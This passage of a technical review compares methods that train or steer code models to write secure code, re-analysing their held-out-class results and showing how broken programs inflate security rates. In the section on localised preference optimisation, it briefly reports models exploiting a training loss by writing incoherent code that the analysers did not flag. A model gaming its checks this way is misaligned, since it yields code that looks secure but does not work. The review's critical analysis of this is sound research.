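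Training on more data sometimes worsened results on a task. StarCoder-1B hashed passwords securely 93% of the time when trained on SVEN's data, but only 3% when trained on the full collection, even though the full collection includes 23 Python examples of that weakness class (CWE-327, weak cryptography). A class can cover many separate decisions, such as which hash function to use and which encryption protocol to allow. Training on examples of one decision may not improve the model's choices on another, and may make them worse.

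### Secure-Instruct and synthetic coverage

If protection stays mostly within the trained classes, developers could train on every class that matters to them. Real repairs are too scarce for this, but a language model can write training examples. In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the MITRE description and a code example for each of 44 classes, and asked for new programs. They kept 15,600 programs in which neither CodeQL nor a second analyser, SonarQube, found a flaw. Each combination of class and language cost $2.87, so 400 classes in six languages would cost about $7,000 at the same rate.

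They tested the resulting models on 93 tasks covering 44 classes, and also tested the versions of CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B that He and colleagues had released with SafeCoder. Their detailed results separate the classes in SafeCoder's data from those outside it. The averages below weight every class equally and are based on CodeQL's results.

| Model | Classes | Original model | SafeCoder | Secure-Instruct |
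|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20 in SafeCoder's data | 43% | 67% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 24 outside it | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 in SafeCoder's data | 47% | 64% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 outside it | 56% | 52% | 57% |

The SafeCoder columns in effect repeat the held-out test independently on more than twice as many classes, and the results agree with the original. They also weaken the case that Mistral is unusual. SafeCoder's Mistral scored three points above the plain model on the ten classes of the original held-out test, but four points below it over all 24. The comparison is imperfect because the baseline here is the plain model, which had no instruction tuning.

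These averages combine large gains and large losses. SafeCoder raised security on array-index validation (CWE-129) from 25% to 49% for CodeLlama and from 26% to 64% for Mistral, which again fits the bounds check learned from out-of-bounds reads. It lowered security on error messages that reveal sensitive information from 60% to 48% for CodeLlama and from 74% to 47% for Mistral. More surprisingly, security on log injection also fell, from 15% to 8% and from 9% to 4% respectively. Log injection, like the injection classes in the training data, comes from passing on outside text unchecked, so these rates should have risen if the models had learned to check outside text in general.

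The training data were written from descriptions of 44 classes, apparently the same 44 that the test covers, although Li and colleagues removed training programs that closely resembled the test tasks. CodeLlama's rise from 50% to 67% on the 24 classes therefore shows that synthetic examples can teach new classes, but not that the model can handle classes it was never taught. Li and colleagues call their method's results on these classes strong generalisation, which is the wrong term for most of what they measured. Mistral gained only one point on these classes even with examples of them, so including a class in the training data does not guarantee protection against it.

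The same paper has data that could support a proper held-out test. Li and colleagues built a smaller collection of 856 secure/vulnerable pairs, which covers only 25 of the 44 classes because the analysers often could not confirm that a program contained the intended flaw. They compared it with a sample of 865 secure programs covering all the class and language combinations. Averaged over four models, the rate was 59.5% with the pairs and 59.8% with the secure programs. The similar rates may mean that extra classes add nothing when the number of examples is fixed, but the two groups of models also used different training losses, and the paper does not report separate results for the 19 classes that the pairs lacked.

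A stronger reason to prefer the synthetic data comes from CWEval, a benchmark that runs programs to check both function and security. CodeLlama's secure-and-functional rate was 8.9% originally, 7.1% with SafeCoder and 22.9% with Secure-Instruct. For Mistral, the rates were 12.5%, 11.5% and 18.3%. SafeCoder's gains under CodeQL did not lead to more programs that were both secure and functional on this benchmark, even though many of the classes it was trained on were probably among the 31 tested.

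### Removing classes from a very broad collection

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether training on many vulnerability classes helps with classes missing from the training data. It does this by deliberately removing some classes from a broad dataset, DiSCo, which contains 9,987 synthetic Python examples in 431 classes. For each example, GPT-4o wrote an insecure program, a repaired version, and an explanation of the flaw and the fix.

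Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to write the explanation followed by the secure program. In the second, it learns to prefer the secure program to the insecure one, based only on the tokens that differ. For the held-out test, Saqib and colleagues trained StarCoder2-7B after removing every example labelled with a class that appears in the SecurityEval and LLMSecEval benchmarks.

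| Training | Insecure programs, SecurityEval | Insecure programs, LLMSecEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| DiSCo without the benchmarks' classes | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| Full DiSCo | 11.4% | 12.6% |

Almost nine tenths of the improvement remained after the removal, a far better result than SafeCoder's on held-out classes. Saqib and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of the data and the connections between classes.

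The experiment probably overstates how well the defence generalises to classes left out of training, because it removed examples by label. GPT-4o had revised the secure programs using reports of every problem that CodeQL and another analyser, Bandit, found, including problems unrelated to the label. An example labelled as a logging flaw could therefore also contain a repaired command injection, and it would stay in the data when examples labelled command injection were removed.

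The scoring has a similar problem, because a program counts as insecure if either analyser finds any flaw in it, not only the flaw the task was meant to provoke. A model could therefore improve its score by avoiding flaws from classes still in its training data. The paper also gives no functional results for the model trained on the reduced data, so some of the fall in insecure code could come from programs that do less.

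Even allowing for these leaks, a drop of about 40 points is too large to dismiss. The breadth of the training data could explain it without the model having any general understanding of security. With hundreds of classes in the data, a missing class is likely to resemble one whose repair also works for it, as the bounds check did for array indexing. SafeCoder's 25 classes included few such matches. The explanations could also have helped, since the model has to name a likely flaw before it writes any code. Training on the full collection without them raised the insecure share on SecurityEval only from 11.4% to 12.2%, but Saqib and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with the reduced data.

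If a flaw is related to a class in the training data, protection that carries over from that class is as useful to a developer as protection from a general principle. An experiment could distinguish the two by removing whole families of related classes from the training data, along with every program containing a repair for any of them, and then counting only the flaws from those families.

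## CoSec, SCoDE and DeepGuard: guiding decoding with learned security signals

SVEN and SafeCoder store what they learn in a prefix or in the model's weights. CoSec, SCoDE and DeepGuard use what they learn to change how the model chooses each token during decoding. All three still need pairs of secure and vulnerable code to learn which tokens are safer. CoSec and DeepGuard use SVEN's pairs, so they have the same nine trained classes. Those two methods' held-out results therefore show whether the same training examples give broader protection when a defence uses them during decoding.

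### CoSec: a small model that proposes each token

*CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a small model on security and uses it to guide a larger one from the same family. The method is designed for models that companies offer as online services, whose weights customers can't change. For the CodeGen models, the small model has 350 million parameters and the larger ones have up to 6.1 billion. The two models must split text into tokens in the same way, because CoSec compares the probabilities they assign to the same token.

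The helper was trained on 710 of SVEN's pairs. Its loss resembles SVEN's without the contrastive term, so the vulnerable program in each pair is used only to identify the tokens the repair changed.

During decoding, the helper draws a token x from its own probabilities. Write S(x) for the probability the helper gave this token and B(x) for the probability from the larger base model. CoSec keeps the token if

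a < min(1, B(x) / S(x))

where the threshold a is normally 0.3. If the token fails this test, the base model draws one instead. The overall probability of writing x is therefore

P(x) = A(x) · S(x) + r · B(x)

where A(x) is 1 for tokens that pass the test and 0 for the rest, and r is the total probability that the helper gives to tokens that fail.

In the earlier example, the base model gives a parameterised query a probability of 0.4 and an unsafe one 0.6. If the helper gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio for the safe token is 0.44. Both tokens pass, and the probability of the safe query rises to 0.9. If the base model gave the safe query only 0.2, the ratio would drop to 0.22 and the safe token would fail. The helper would propose it nine times in ten, but CoSec would discard it every time, and the base model would then choose it one time in five. The safe query's final probability would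 be 0.18, slightly below the 0.2 it would have with no defence.

Li and colleagues describe the rule as accepting a token when the helper's confidence is high enough relative to the base model's, but in the formula, a token is more likely to be rejected the more the helper's confidence exceeds the base model's. This stops the helper from introducing tokens that the stronger base model rates as very unlikely, but it also means that CoSec can promote a safe token only if the base model already gives it a fairly high probability. On a held-out class, the helper must also happen to favour the right token without having trained on a repair for that class.

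### CoSec's results on four held-out classes

The held-out test uses 12 scenarios from He and Vechev's experiments, three for each of four vulnerability classes. The figures are raw security rates without and with CoSec.

| Held-out class | CodeGen-2.7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | StarCoderBase-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-119, buffer overflow | 56.2% → 65.9% | 42.2% → 51.7% | 69.7% → 68.1% |
| CWE-502, deserialisation | 39.3% → 62.2% | 91.4% → 100% | 31.2% → 42.7% |
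| CWE-732, incorrect permission | 69.8% → 47.9% | 86.1% → 97.0% | 50.0% → 60.0% |
| CWE-798, hard-coded credentials | 37.4% → 76.3% | 63.7% → 68.3% | 61.4% → 53.1% |
| Average | 50.7% → 63.1% | 70.9% → 79.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 37.14% for CodeGen. This figure averages four relative changes, so the doubling of a low score on credentials dominates it. The average score rose by 12.4 points, or about one and a half scenarios.

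The results for CodeGen resemble SVEN's, as expected from their shared training data. Deserialisation and credentials improved most, and incorrect permission again got worse, by 21.9 points. The improvement on credentials is as doubtful as SVEN's. Deserialisation, the class where a model can succeed by choosing a function with "safe" in its name, is the only one that improved on all three models.

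Surprisingly, CoSec's gains were smaller on trained classes than on held-out ones. With both models at the same sampling temperature, it raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's raw rate by at most 3.2 points on trained classes, compared with 8.4 points on held-out classes. For CodeGen-2.7B, the gain on trained classes was between 7 and 10 points, which was also below the held-out gain and far below the 33 points that SVEN's prefix achieved on the same model. Twelve scenarios are too few to show that CoSec works better on classes it never saw. A more cautious reading is that CoSec had little effect on trained classes, so there was little protection to lose on held-out ones.

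These rates don't measure whether the programs worked. Li and colleagues tested functionality separately on HumanEval, where the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 10.1% for CodeGen-2.7B and from 43.7% to 38.5% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They acknowledge that measuring the two separately is a weakness, since CodeQL has nothing to flag in code that never reaches the risky operation.

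In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later ran CoSec on CodeGuard+ scenarios from the nine trained classes, checking the same programs for both function and security. Averaged over five models, the secure-and-functional rate was 62.3% with CoSec and 63.8% with no defence. A method that does not increase the number of secure, working programs on its trained classes has little to offer on other classes, whatever its raw security rate. CoSec's developers have since added a stage before the security training, in which the helper learns to write working code from a stronger model's outputs (knowledge distillation).

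CoSec is also slow because two models must process every token. In tests on six models, Wang and colleagues found that CoSec took about twice as long as the undefended model to generate 20 tokens.

### SCoDE: steering at the output

SCoDE, which Li Huang, Meng Yan and colleagues published in 2026 in *Steer your model*, replaces the second model with a single trained matrix. In its last step, a language model computes logits by multiplying its final hidden state by the output embedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. According to Wang and colleagues, SCoDE trains a steering matrix at this layer and applies it by contrastive decoding, and developers can transfer the matrix between models.

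Contrastive decoding compares two sets of scores for the next token and favours tokens that do better in one set than in the other. A common form is

z′ = z + β(z₊ − z₋)

where z is the ordinary logit, z₊ and z₋ are logits from a desired and an undesired version of the model, and β sets the strength. If a safe function name scores 3 in the desired version and 2 in the undesired one, then β = 2 adds 2 to its logit. Tokens that have the same score in both versions, which in code means most of them, don't change.

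Because the logits depend on the hidden state, this kind of steering can favour a token in one context and not in another, but it still has to learn from examples which tokens to favour in which contexts. SCoDE's training collection has more than 34,000 examples, about as many as SafeCoder's, and covers three of the four classes in the usual held-out test. That test therefore mostly measures how SCoDE performs on classes it was trained on.

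SCoDE slows generation much less than CoSec does. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, it added 4% to 33% to generation time, depending on the model. It took longer to train, at 1.9 to 4.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with less than 0.4 hours for CoSec.

### DeepGuard and the final-layer bottleneck

The DeepGuard paper proposes a reason why earlier defences might generalise poorly. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a hidden state, and only the last hidden state feeds the output embedding. Huang and colleagues argue that training methods such as SVEN and SafeCoder take their signal almost entirely from this last layer, where the model has already reshaped its information to predict the next token. They call this reliance the final-layer bottleneck. Clues that separate vulnerable from secure code may be easier to find in earlier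 layers.

They trained a linear probe on every layer of five models to look for these clues. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, here to predict whether the code is vulnerable. If a probe this simple succeeds, the information must be easy to read from that layer. The table gives each probe's confidence, with layers numbered from 0.

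| Model | Last layer | Layer with the highest confidence | Confidence there | Confidence at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B | 31 | 9 | 0.9995 | 0.857 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35 | 9 | 0.890 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 23 | 7 | 0.661 | 0.498 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 31 | 22 | 0.795 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 27 | 27 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Confidence peaks before the last layer in four of the five models, which supports the basic claim. This result gives much weaker support to DeepGuard's design, because DeepGuard reads only the top four layers and the peak lies below them in all four models. In Seed-Coder-8B, for example, the peak is at layer 9, while DeepGuard reads layers 28 to 31. DeepGuard reads the peak layer only in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the one model without a bottleneck.

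The probes also can't establish that the earlier layers represent security in general, because a classifier can use any regular difference between the two sets of programs, such as a certain function name. Training probes on some weakness classes and testing them on others would be more informative, but Huang and colleagues report no such test.

### How DeepGuard turns layers into a token bias

DeepGuard combines fine-tuning with guided decoding, and it trains on SVEN's 803 pairs. For each token, an attention module merges the hidden states h₁ to h₄ from the top four layers. It computes their mean, h̄, and compares each layer with it:

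αᵢ = softmaxᵢ( (h̄W_Q) · (hᵢW_K) / √D )

h_agg = Σ αᵢ hᵢW_V

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned, and D is the length of a hidden state. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, so the merged state can draw mostly on one layer for one token and on another layer for the next.

A small neural network, the security analyser, takes this merged state together with a learned vector for the token itself. It gives every token a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more secure, and the score of a whole program is the average over its tokens. Training uses the loss

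L_sec = max(0, Δ − (s_sec − s_vul))

where s_sec and s_vul are the scores of the two programs in a pair and Δ is the gap that training aims for. With Δ = 0.3 and scores of 0.7 and 0.6, for instance, the loss is 0.2, and it reaches zero once the gap is 0.3. Two further terms train the model to write the secure programs and keep its predictions near the original model's. The total is L_gen + 0.5 · L_sec + L_KL.

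Separately, DeepGuard keeps a number for every token in the vocabulary. The number goes up by a fixed step whenever the token appears in a secure training program and down whenever it appears in a vulnerable one, within limits of −1 and 1. Most tokens stay near zero because they are equally common in both. In the finished list, `return`, `if` and `args` (1.00), `NULL` (0.99) and `subprocess` (0.75) are at the top, and `format` (−1.00), `os` (−0.45) and `sql` (−0.42) are at the bottom.

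When a developer enters a prompt, the analyser scores it once. DeepGuard then computes a bias for every token and adds it to the logits at every step:

b = (1 − s_prompt) · T / max|T|

z′ = z + b

Here T is the list of token numbers and s_prompt is the prompt's average score. The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The analyser gives risky-looking prompts low scores, so they get a stronger bias.

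Suppose a model is writing code to run a system command, and its next token will be `os` with probability 0.6 or `subprocess` with probability 0.4. The prompt scores 0.4, so the multiplier is 0.6. The bias is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for `subprocess` and 0.6 × −0.45 = −0.27 for `os`. This raises the logit of `subprocess` relative to that of `os` by 0.72, which multiplies the odds of `subprocess` by about 2.05 and raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.58.

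The effect is probably much larger in the experiments, because Huang and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies every gap between logits by ten. If the temperature is applied after the bias is added, as is usual, the bias raises the probability of `subprocess` in the same example from 2% to 96%. A modest bias can therefore reverse a model's choice in nearly every program it writes for a scenario.

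### A held-out result without the broken programs

On vulnerability classes in its training data, DeepGuard raised the average secure-and-functional rate across five models from 63.8% to 74.8%. The gain was 19 points on Seed-Coder-8B but less than 2 points on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Huang and colleagues write that DeepGuard had the best conditional security rate on all five models, but their results table shows constrained decoding ahead on both DeepSeek models.

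The DeepGuard paper tests held-out classes on the usual 12 CodeGuard+ scenarios and reports only the conditional security rate. It describes DeepGuard's rate as high on every model, whereas SVEN's dropped more on some, such as DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. The paper concludes that using several layers can improve transfer to held-out classes, and it treats success on these scenarios as a sign that a model has learned fundamental security principles.

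This evidence can't support such a strong conclusion. A defence can raise the conditional rate by breaking insecure programs, and three of these five models already scored around 90% on the same scenarios without a defence. Wang and colleagues later repeated the test with the functional results included, and DeepGuard looked considerably worse.

### What produces the gain

Huang and colleagues also switched off parts of DeepGuard one at a time on Seed-Coder-8B. They tested only the trained classes, but the results show which parts contribute to its performance. The table uses the published rates to split all the generated programs into three groups, and adds the conditional rate.

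| Version | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working | Conditional security rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.8% | 23.1% | 15.1% | 72.8% |
| DeepGuard without the bias | 61.5% | 23.3% | 15.2% | 72.5% |
| Bias with random token numbers | 61.1% | 9.1% | 29.8% | 87.0% |
| Bias with a fixed strength of 0.5 | 66.9% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 81.0% |
| Trained without L_sec | 59.1% | 5.8% | 35.1% | 91.0% |
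| Last layer only | 73.8% | 8.9% | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Full DeepGuard | 80.7% | 5.9% | 13.4% | 93.2% |

Without the bias, the conditional rate falls from 93.21% to 72.52%, just below the base model's 72.77%. Fine-tuning alone therefore did not make Seed-Coder more secure, even though it used signals from four layers. SVEN's prefix, trained on pairs from the same collection, raised this model's secure-and-functional rate to 74.2%, so the pairs did contain useful information.

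The losses may explain why DeepGuard's weights learned so little. L_sec depends on the analyser's scores and contains no token probabilities, so training can reduce it by making the analyser better at telling programs apart without making the model more likely to write the secure version. L_gen rewards secure programs, but it spreads the reward over all their tokens instead of concentrating it on the few that the repair changed.

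Because the weights contribute so little, the earlier layers affect the output mainly through s_prompt, a single number for each prompt that sets the strength of the bias. The token list alone determines which tokens the bias favours. DeepGuard might therefore correctly rate a deserialisation prompt as risky without any information about which loading function is safe. It would then strengthen a bias learned from nine other classes.

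The result for the last layer alone supports the same conclusion. Despite the supposed bottleneck, that version achieved 12 of the 19 points gained in the secure-and-functional rate. The rate was 80.2% with two layers, 80.7% with four and 81.6% with six. The test has 17 scenarios, each worth 5.9 points, so the extra layers made a difference of little more than one scenario.

The analyser's contribution is hard to judge. Replacing its prompt scores with a fixed strength of 0.5 cut the secure-and-functional rate to 66.9%, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the prompt scores make the bias more precise. The scores might instead produce a stronger bias on average. Testing several fixed strengths would separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues tested only one.

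The clearest reason for caution about the held-out result is that random token numbers, which contain no security knowledge, raised the conditional rate by 14 points on trained classes. The share of working, secure programs hardly changed, while many working but insecure programs disappeared and the share of broken programs doubled. Removing L_sec left the analyser untrained and had a similar effect, with a conditional rate of 91.0% and more than a third of the programs broken. Since noise can raise the conditional rate, a high rate on held-out classes is very weak evidence of transferred knowledge.

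### What the token list could do for a new class

The list may still help with some held-out classes. Favouring `if` and `NULL` encourages a model to write checks, which could help with array indexing under CWE-119, as SVEN's training on bounds checks probably did.

The list could do harm in other cases. The low score for `os` makes sense for command injection, where `os.system` is a common mistake. But in one CWE-732 scenario, the task is to write a Python program that lets only a file's owner read or write it. The usual way to do this is to call `os.chmod`, and a bias against `os` makes this correct answer less likely. Some of the other low scores seem to reflect accidents of the training programs, such as −0.33 for `fake` and −0.30 for `_plan`, which have no obvious connection with security.

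Huang and colleagues could test this by running the held-out scenarios with the bias on and off and reporting each class separately. If the bias causes any gain, the gain should appear on tasks whose solutions use favoured tokens and become a loss on tasks like the `os.chmod` one. If the conditional rate is just as high with the bias off, the base model's existing knowledge or the fine-tuning would explain it. A complete test would use several models, since the weights' lack of effect may be specific to Seed-Coder.

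### The cost of the bias

The same bias applies to code with no security risk, where it can lower the probability of tokens the code needs. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval with three models.

| Model | Base model | DeepGuard without the bias | Full DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 52.4% | 62.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 34.8% | 29.4% | 24.5% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 77.4% | 79.6% | 72.1% |

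Turning on the bias lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5 to 8 points on each model. Huang and colleagues attribute the overall loss mainly to the bias, but on DeepSeek-Coder the fine-tuning alone lowered the share by 5.4 points, slightly more than the further drop from the bias. They suggest switching the bias off when general functionality matters more, though on Seed-Coder this would also remove all of the measured protection.

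Applying the bias takes little compute because the analyser runs only once, before the model writes anything. Wang and colleagues found that DeepGuard increased generation time by 5% to 15%. But DeepGuard can't adjust the bias if a risk first appears halfway through a program, so Huang and colleagues tried recomputing it at regular intervals while generating 300 tokens.

| Bias recomputed | Time | Increase |
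|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.9 s | – |
| Every 64 tokens | 9.6 s | 39% |
| Every 16 tokens | 20.4 s | 196% |
| Every 4 tokens | 63.7 s | 825% |
| Every token | 239.1 s | 3,372% |

They recommend updating the bias every 64 tokens as a practical compromise, but they report only how long this takes, not whether it makes the code more secure. An insecure database call can be much shorter than 64 tokens, so the model could finish writing one before the next update. Even updating after every token would change only the strength of the bias, and the list of favoured tokens would still be the same for every weakness class.

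## SecVecCoder: weight arithmetic and a comparison of six defences

DeepGuard's held-out results don't include how many of the programs worked. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues ran DeepGuard and four other defences on the same 12 scenarios and counted the programs that were both secure and functional. They also introduced a sixth defence, SecVecCoder. It trains two copies of a model on SVEN's 803 pairs, one to write the secure programs and one to write the vulnerable ones, and then combines their weights by addition and subtraction.

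The resulting model uses no prefix, helper model or token bias, so it generates code about as fast as the original. Training took 0.7 to 1.8 GPU-hours, depending on the model.

### Subtracting one model from another

The idea comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tune a model on some task and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a task vector, a list with one number for every weight in the model:

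τ = W_tuned − W_base

Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Adding a multiple of τ strengthens what the model learned, and subtracting τ should push the model in the opposite direction.

To test subtraction, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the toxic share of its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled version of the task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the share only to 1.8%, and a random vector of the same size had no effect.

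SecVecCoder treats vulnerable code like the toxic comments, but also adds a vector learned from secure code:

W_new = W_base + τ_sec − 1.5 · τ_insec

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.48 in the vulnerable copy. The two vectors are 0.03 and −0.02 for this weight, so the new weight is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.56. When the copies move in opposite directions, as here, the formula moves the weight further in the secure direction. If the vulnerable copy had moved up to 0.52, the new weight would be 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.50, and the secure copy's training would have no effect on it.

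The same holds for the vectors as wholes. If they have equal length, they split into a shared part c and an opposed part s, with τ_sec = c + s and τ_insec = c − s. The formula then gives

τ_sec − 1.5 · τ_insec = 2.5s − 0.5c

SecVecCoder multiplies the difference between its secure-code and vulnerable-code copies by 2.5 and partly reverses whatever both copies learned. That could include useful things, such as how to complete this kind of programming task, so the method works best when the copies have learned little in common.

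### Localised preference optimisation

Wang and colleagues measured the shared part with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They compared three ways of training the two copies.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeCoder's training | Localised preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +0.58 | +0.18 | −0.52 |
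| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +0.58 | +0.16 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | +0.77 | +0.58 | −0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +0.77 | +0.50 | −0.73 |
| StarCoder2-3B | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.03 |
| StarCoder2-7B | +0.33 | +0.21 | −0.03 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the secure and vulnerable vectors point in largely the same direction. The two programs in a pair share most of their tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so the two model copies learn mostly the same things.

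Localised preference optimisation (LPO) concentrates on the tokens that differ. Saqib Hasan and colleagues developed it for the second stage of their training on DiSCo, the collection of 431 classes. As in SVEN and SafeCoder, m_t marks the differing tokens. Each program c, with |c| tokens, gets a score based on those tokens alone, and the loss compares the two scores:

s(c) = (1/|c|) · Σ m_t · log P(c_t)

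Δ = β · [s(secure) − s(vulnerable)]

L_sec = −log σ(Δ − γ) − (ε/|c|) · Σ (1 − m_t) · log P(c_t)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the second sum runs over the secure program. Wang and colleagues use β = 10, γ = 5.4 and ε = 0.05.

Suppose both programs have 100 tokens, ten of which differ, and the model gives each differing token a probability of 0.5. Then Δ is 0 and the first term of the loss is 5.4. Δ would reach 5.4, and the term would fall to 0.69, if the probability of each differing token rose to nearly 1 in the secure program and fell to about 0.0045 in the vulnerable one. The model therefore has to make the vulnerable tokens very unlikely, not just slightly less likely than the secure ones.

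The second term protects the rest of the program, which a loss this demanding can damage. When Hasan and colleagues removed that term for StarCoder2-7B, the share of insecure programs fell from 11.4% to 8.0%, but so did the share of general coding problems solved, from 38.9% to 27.4%. They found that models could exploit the loss by writing incoherent code, which the analysers did not flag. When they kept the term but compared whole programs instead of the differing tokens, 32.0% of programs were insecure, no better than before the preference training.

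The vulnerable copy trains on a reversed version of the loss, but the published formula does not reverse it exactly. Its preference term is already close to zero when Δ is 0, so a copy could nearly satisfy it without preferring vulnerable code. The published target may be a misprint for −5.4.

Opposed vectors are largely expected when two losses push the same quantity in opposite directions. They show that LPO separates the secure programs in the training pairs from the vulnerable ones, but the difference could represent the repairs for nine vulnerability classes just as easily as security in general.

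The subtraction has some theoretical support. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that subtracting a task vector can remove one task when the other tasks are unrelated to it or contradict it. The proof covers simple yes-or-no classification, which is very different from writing programs. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that weight changes, though simple to add, can interact and affect a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

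### Choosing a strength of 1.5

Wang and colleagues tried three formulas: subtracting the insecure vector alone, adding the difference between the two vectors, and the formula above. They tested seven strengths for each formula and each kind of training, and found that very high strengths broke programs. With the best setting chosen separately for each model, LPO vectors raised the secure-and-functional rate on trained classes by an average of 36% over the base model, compared with 22% for SafeCoder's training and 10% for ordinary fine-tuning.

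SecVecCoder uses the third formula and a strength of 1.5 because this combination had the highest average score on the 17 trained-class test scenarios. The training settings, by contrast, were chosen on six separate validation scenarios. The rival defences ran with their developers' recommended settings. SecVecCoder's score on trained classes, the best of any defence on five of the six models, is therefore somewhat flattering.

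The 12 held-out scenarios played no part in this choice, so the held-out results don't have the same bias.

### Six defences on the held-out scenarios

The table gives secure-and-functional rates, with 100 programs per scenario. SVEN uses a prefix trained on nine vulnerability classes, SafeCoder uses instruction tuning on 25, and CoSec, SCoDE and DeepGuard guide decoding with learned security signals. The last row is a simple average over the six models.

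| Model | Base | SVEN | SafeCoder | CoSec | SCoDE | DeepGuard | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 73.3% | 74.7% | 73.0% | 68.0% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.7% | 59.0% | 67.7% | 45.7% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.5% | 63.7% | 83.0% | 52.0% | 71.7% | 39.0% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 51.3% | 64.7% | 63.3% | 52.0% | 45.3% | 48.7% | 68.7% |
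| StarCoder2-3B | 44.2% | 45.3% | 76.0% | 48.7% | 17.7% | 36.0% | 56.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 46.7% | 54.7% | 78.3% | 56.3% | 59.7% | 29.3% | 48.7% |
| Average | 51.6% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 53.8% | 47.5% | 43.4% | 70.7% |

SafeCoder and SecVecCoder did much better than the others on average, but only SecVecCoder did so without training on any of the four classes. The fairest comparison is with SVEN, CoSec and DeepGuard, the three other defences whose security examples came from the same collection as SecVecCoder's. SecVecCoder beat all three on every model except StarCoder2-7B, where SVEN and CoSec did better.

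Two defences produced fewer usable programs on held-out classes than no defence did. DeepGuard raised the average rate of usable programs by 8.3 points on trained classes but lowered it by 8.2 points on held-out ones. SCoDE raised it by 3.4 points on trained classes and lowered it by 4.2 on held-out ones, even though its own training data include three of the four held-out classes.

### DeepGuard's perfect score

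On DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, all of DeepGuard's working programs were secure, a conditional rate of 100% compared with 90.8% for the base model. Judged by these two figures alone, DeepGuard would appear to have generalised almost perfectly to the held-out classes.

But only 39.0% of DeepGuard's programs worked, compared with 63.3% of the base model's. Out of 1,200 programs, the base model wrote about 690 that worked and were secure, and 70 that worked but were insecure. DeepGuard wrote 468 that worked and were secure, about 222 fewer than the base model, and none that worked but were insecure.

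On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and StarCoder2-3B, DeepGuard also had a conditional rate of 100% and a secure-and-functional rate below the base model's. Huang and colleagues claim that DeepGuard transfers well to held-out classes, but they base this on the conditional rate alone, which does not reflect the drop in the secure-and-functional rate.

The raw security rate would not have revealed it either, since DeepGuard scored 98.7% on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program may never reach the flaw if it leaves out the requested operation.

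DeepGuard hardly affected how often this model's programs worked on trained classes (80.7%, against 82.9% for the base model). The damage appeared only on held-out classes, perhaps because a list of favoured tokens learned from nine classes steered the model away from tokens that other tasks need. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Where the 39-point gain came from

SecVecCoder's largest held-out gain was on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where the secure-and-functional rate rose by 39.1 points, from 36.7% to 75.8%. Wang and colleagues report this gain in their abstract. Most of it came from programs that previously didn't work.

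The secure-and-functional rate equals the functional rate multiplied by the conditional rate. The functional rate rose from 41.7% to 80.8%, and the conditional rate from 88.0% to 93.8%. If only the functional rate had changed, the secure-and-functional rate would have been 0.808 × 88.0% = 71.1%, a gain of 34.4 points. The higher conditional rate accounts for the remaining 4.7 points. If the conditional rate is changed first, about 37 points come from the functional rate and 2 from the conditional rate.

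Counting programs shows the same thing. SecVecCoder added hundreds of good programs, while the number of working but insecure programs stayed at about 60 out of 1,200 (5.0%).

The same calculation for all six models gives these results:

| Model | Functional rate | Conditional rate | Total gain | From function | From security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80.0% → 100% | 91.6% → 91.7% | 18.4 | 18.3 | 0.1 |
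| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.7% → 80.8% | 88.0% → 93.8% | 39.1 | 34.4 | 4.7 |
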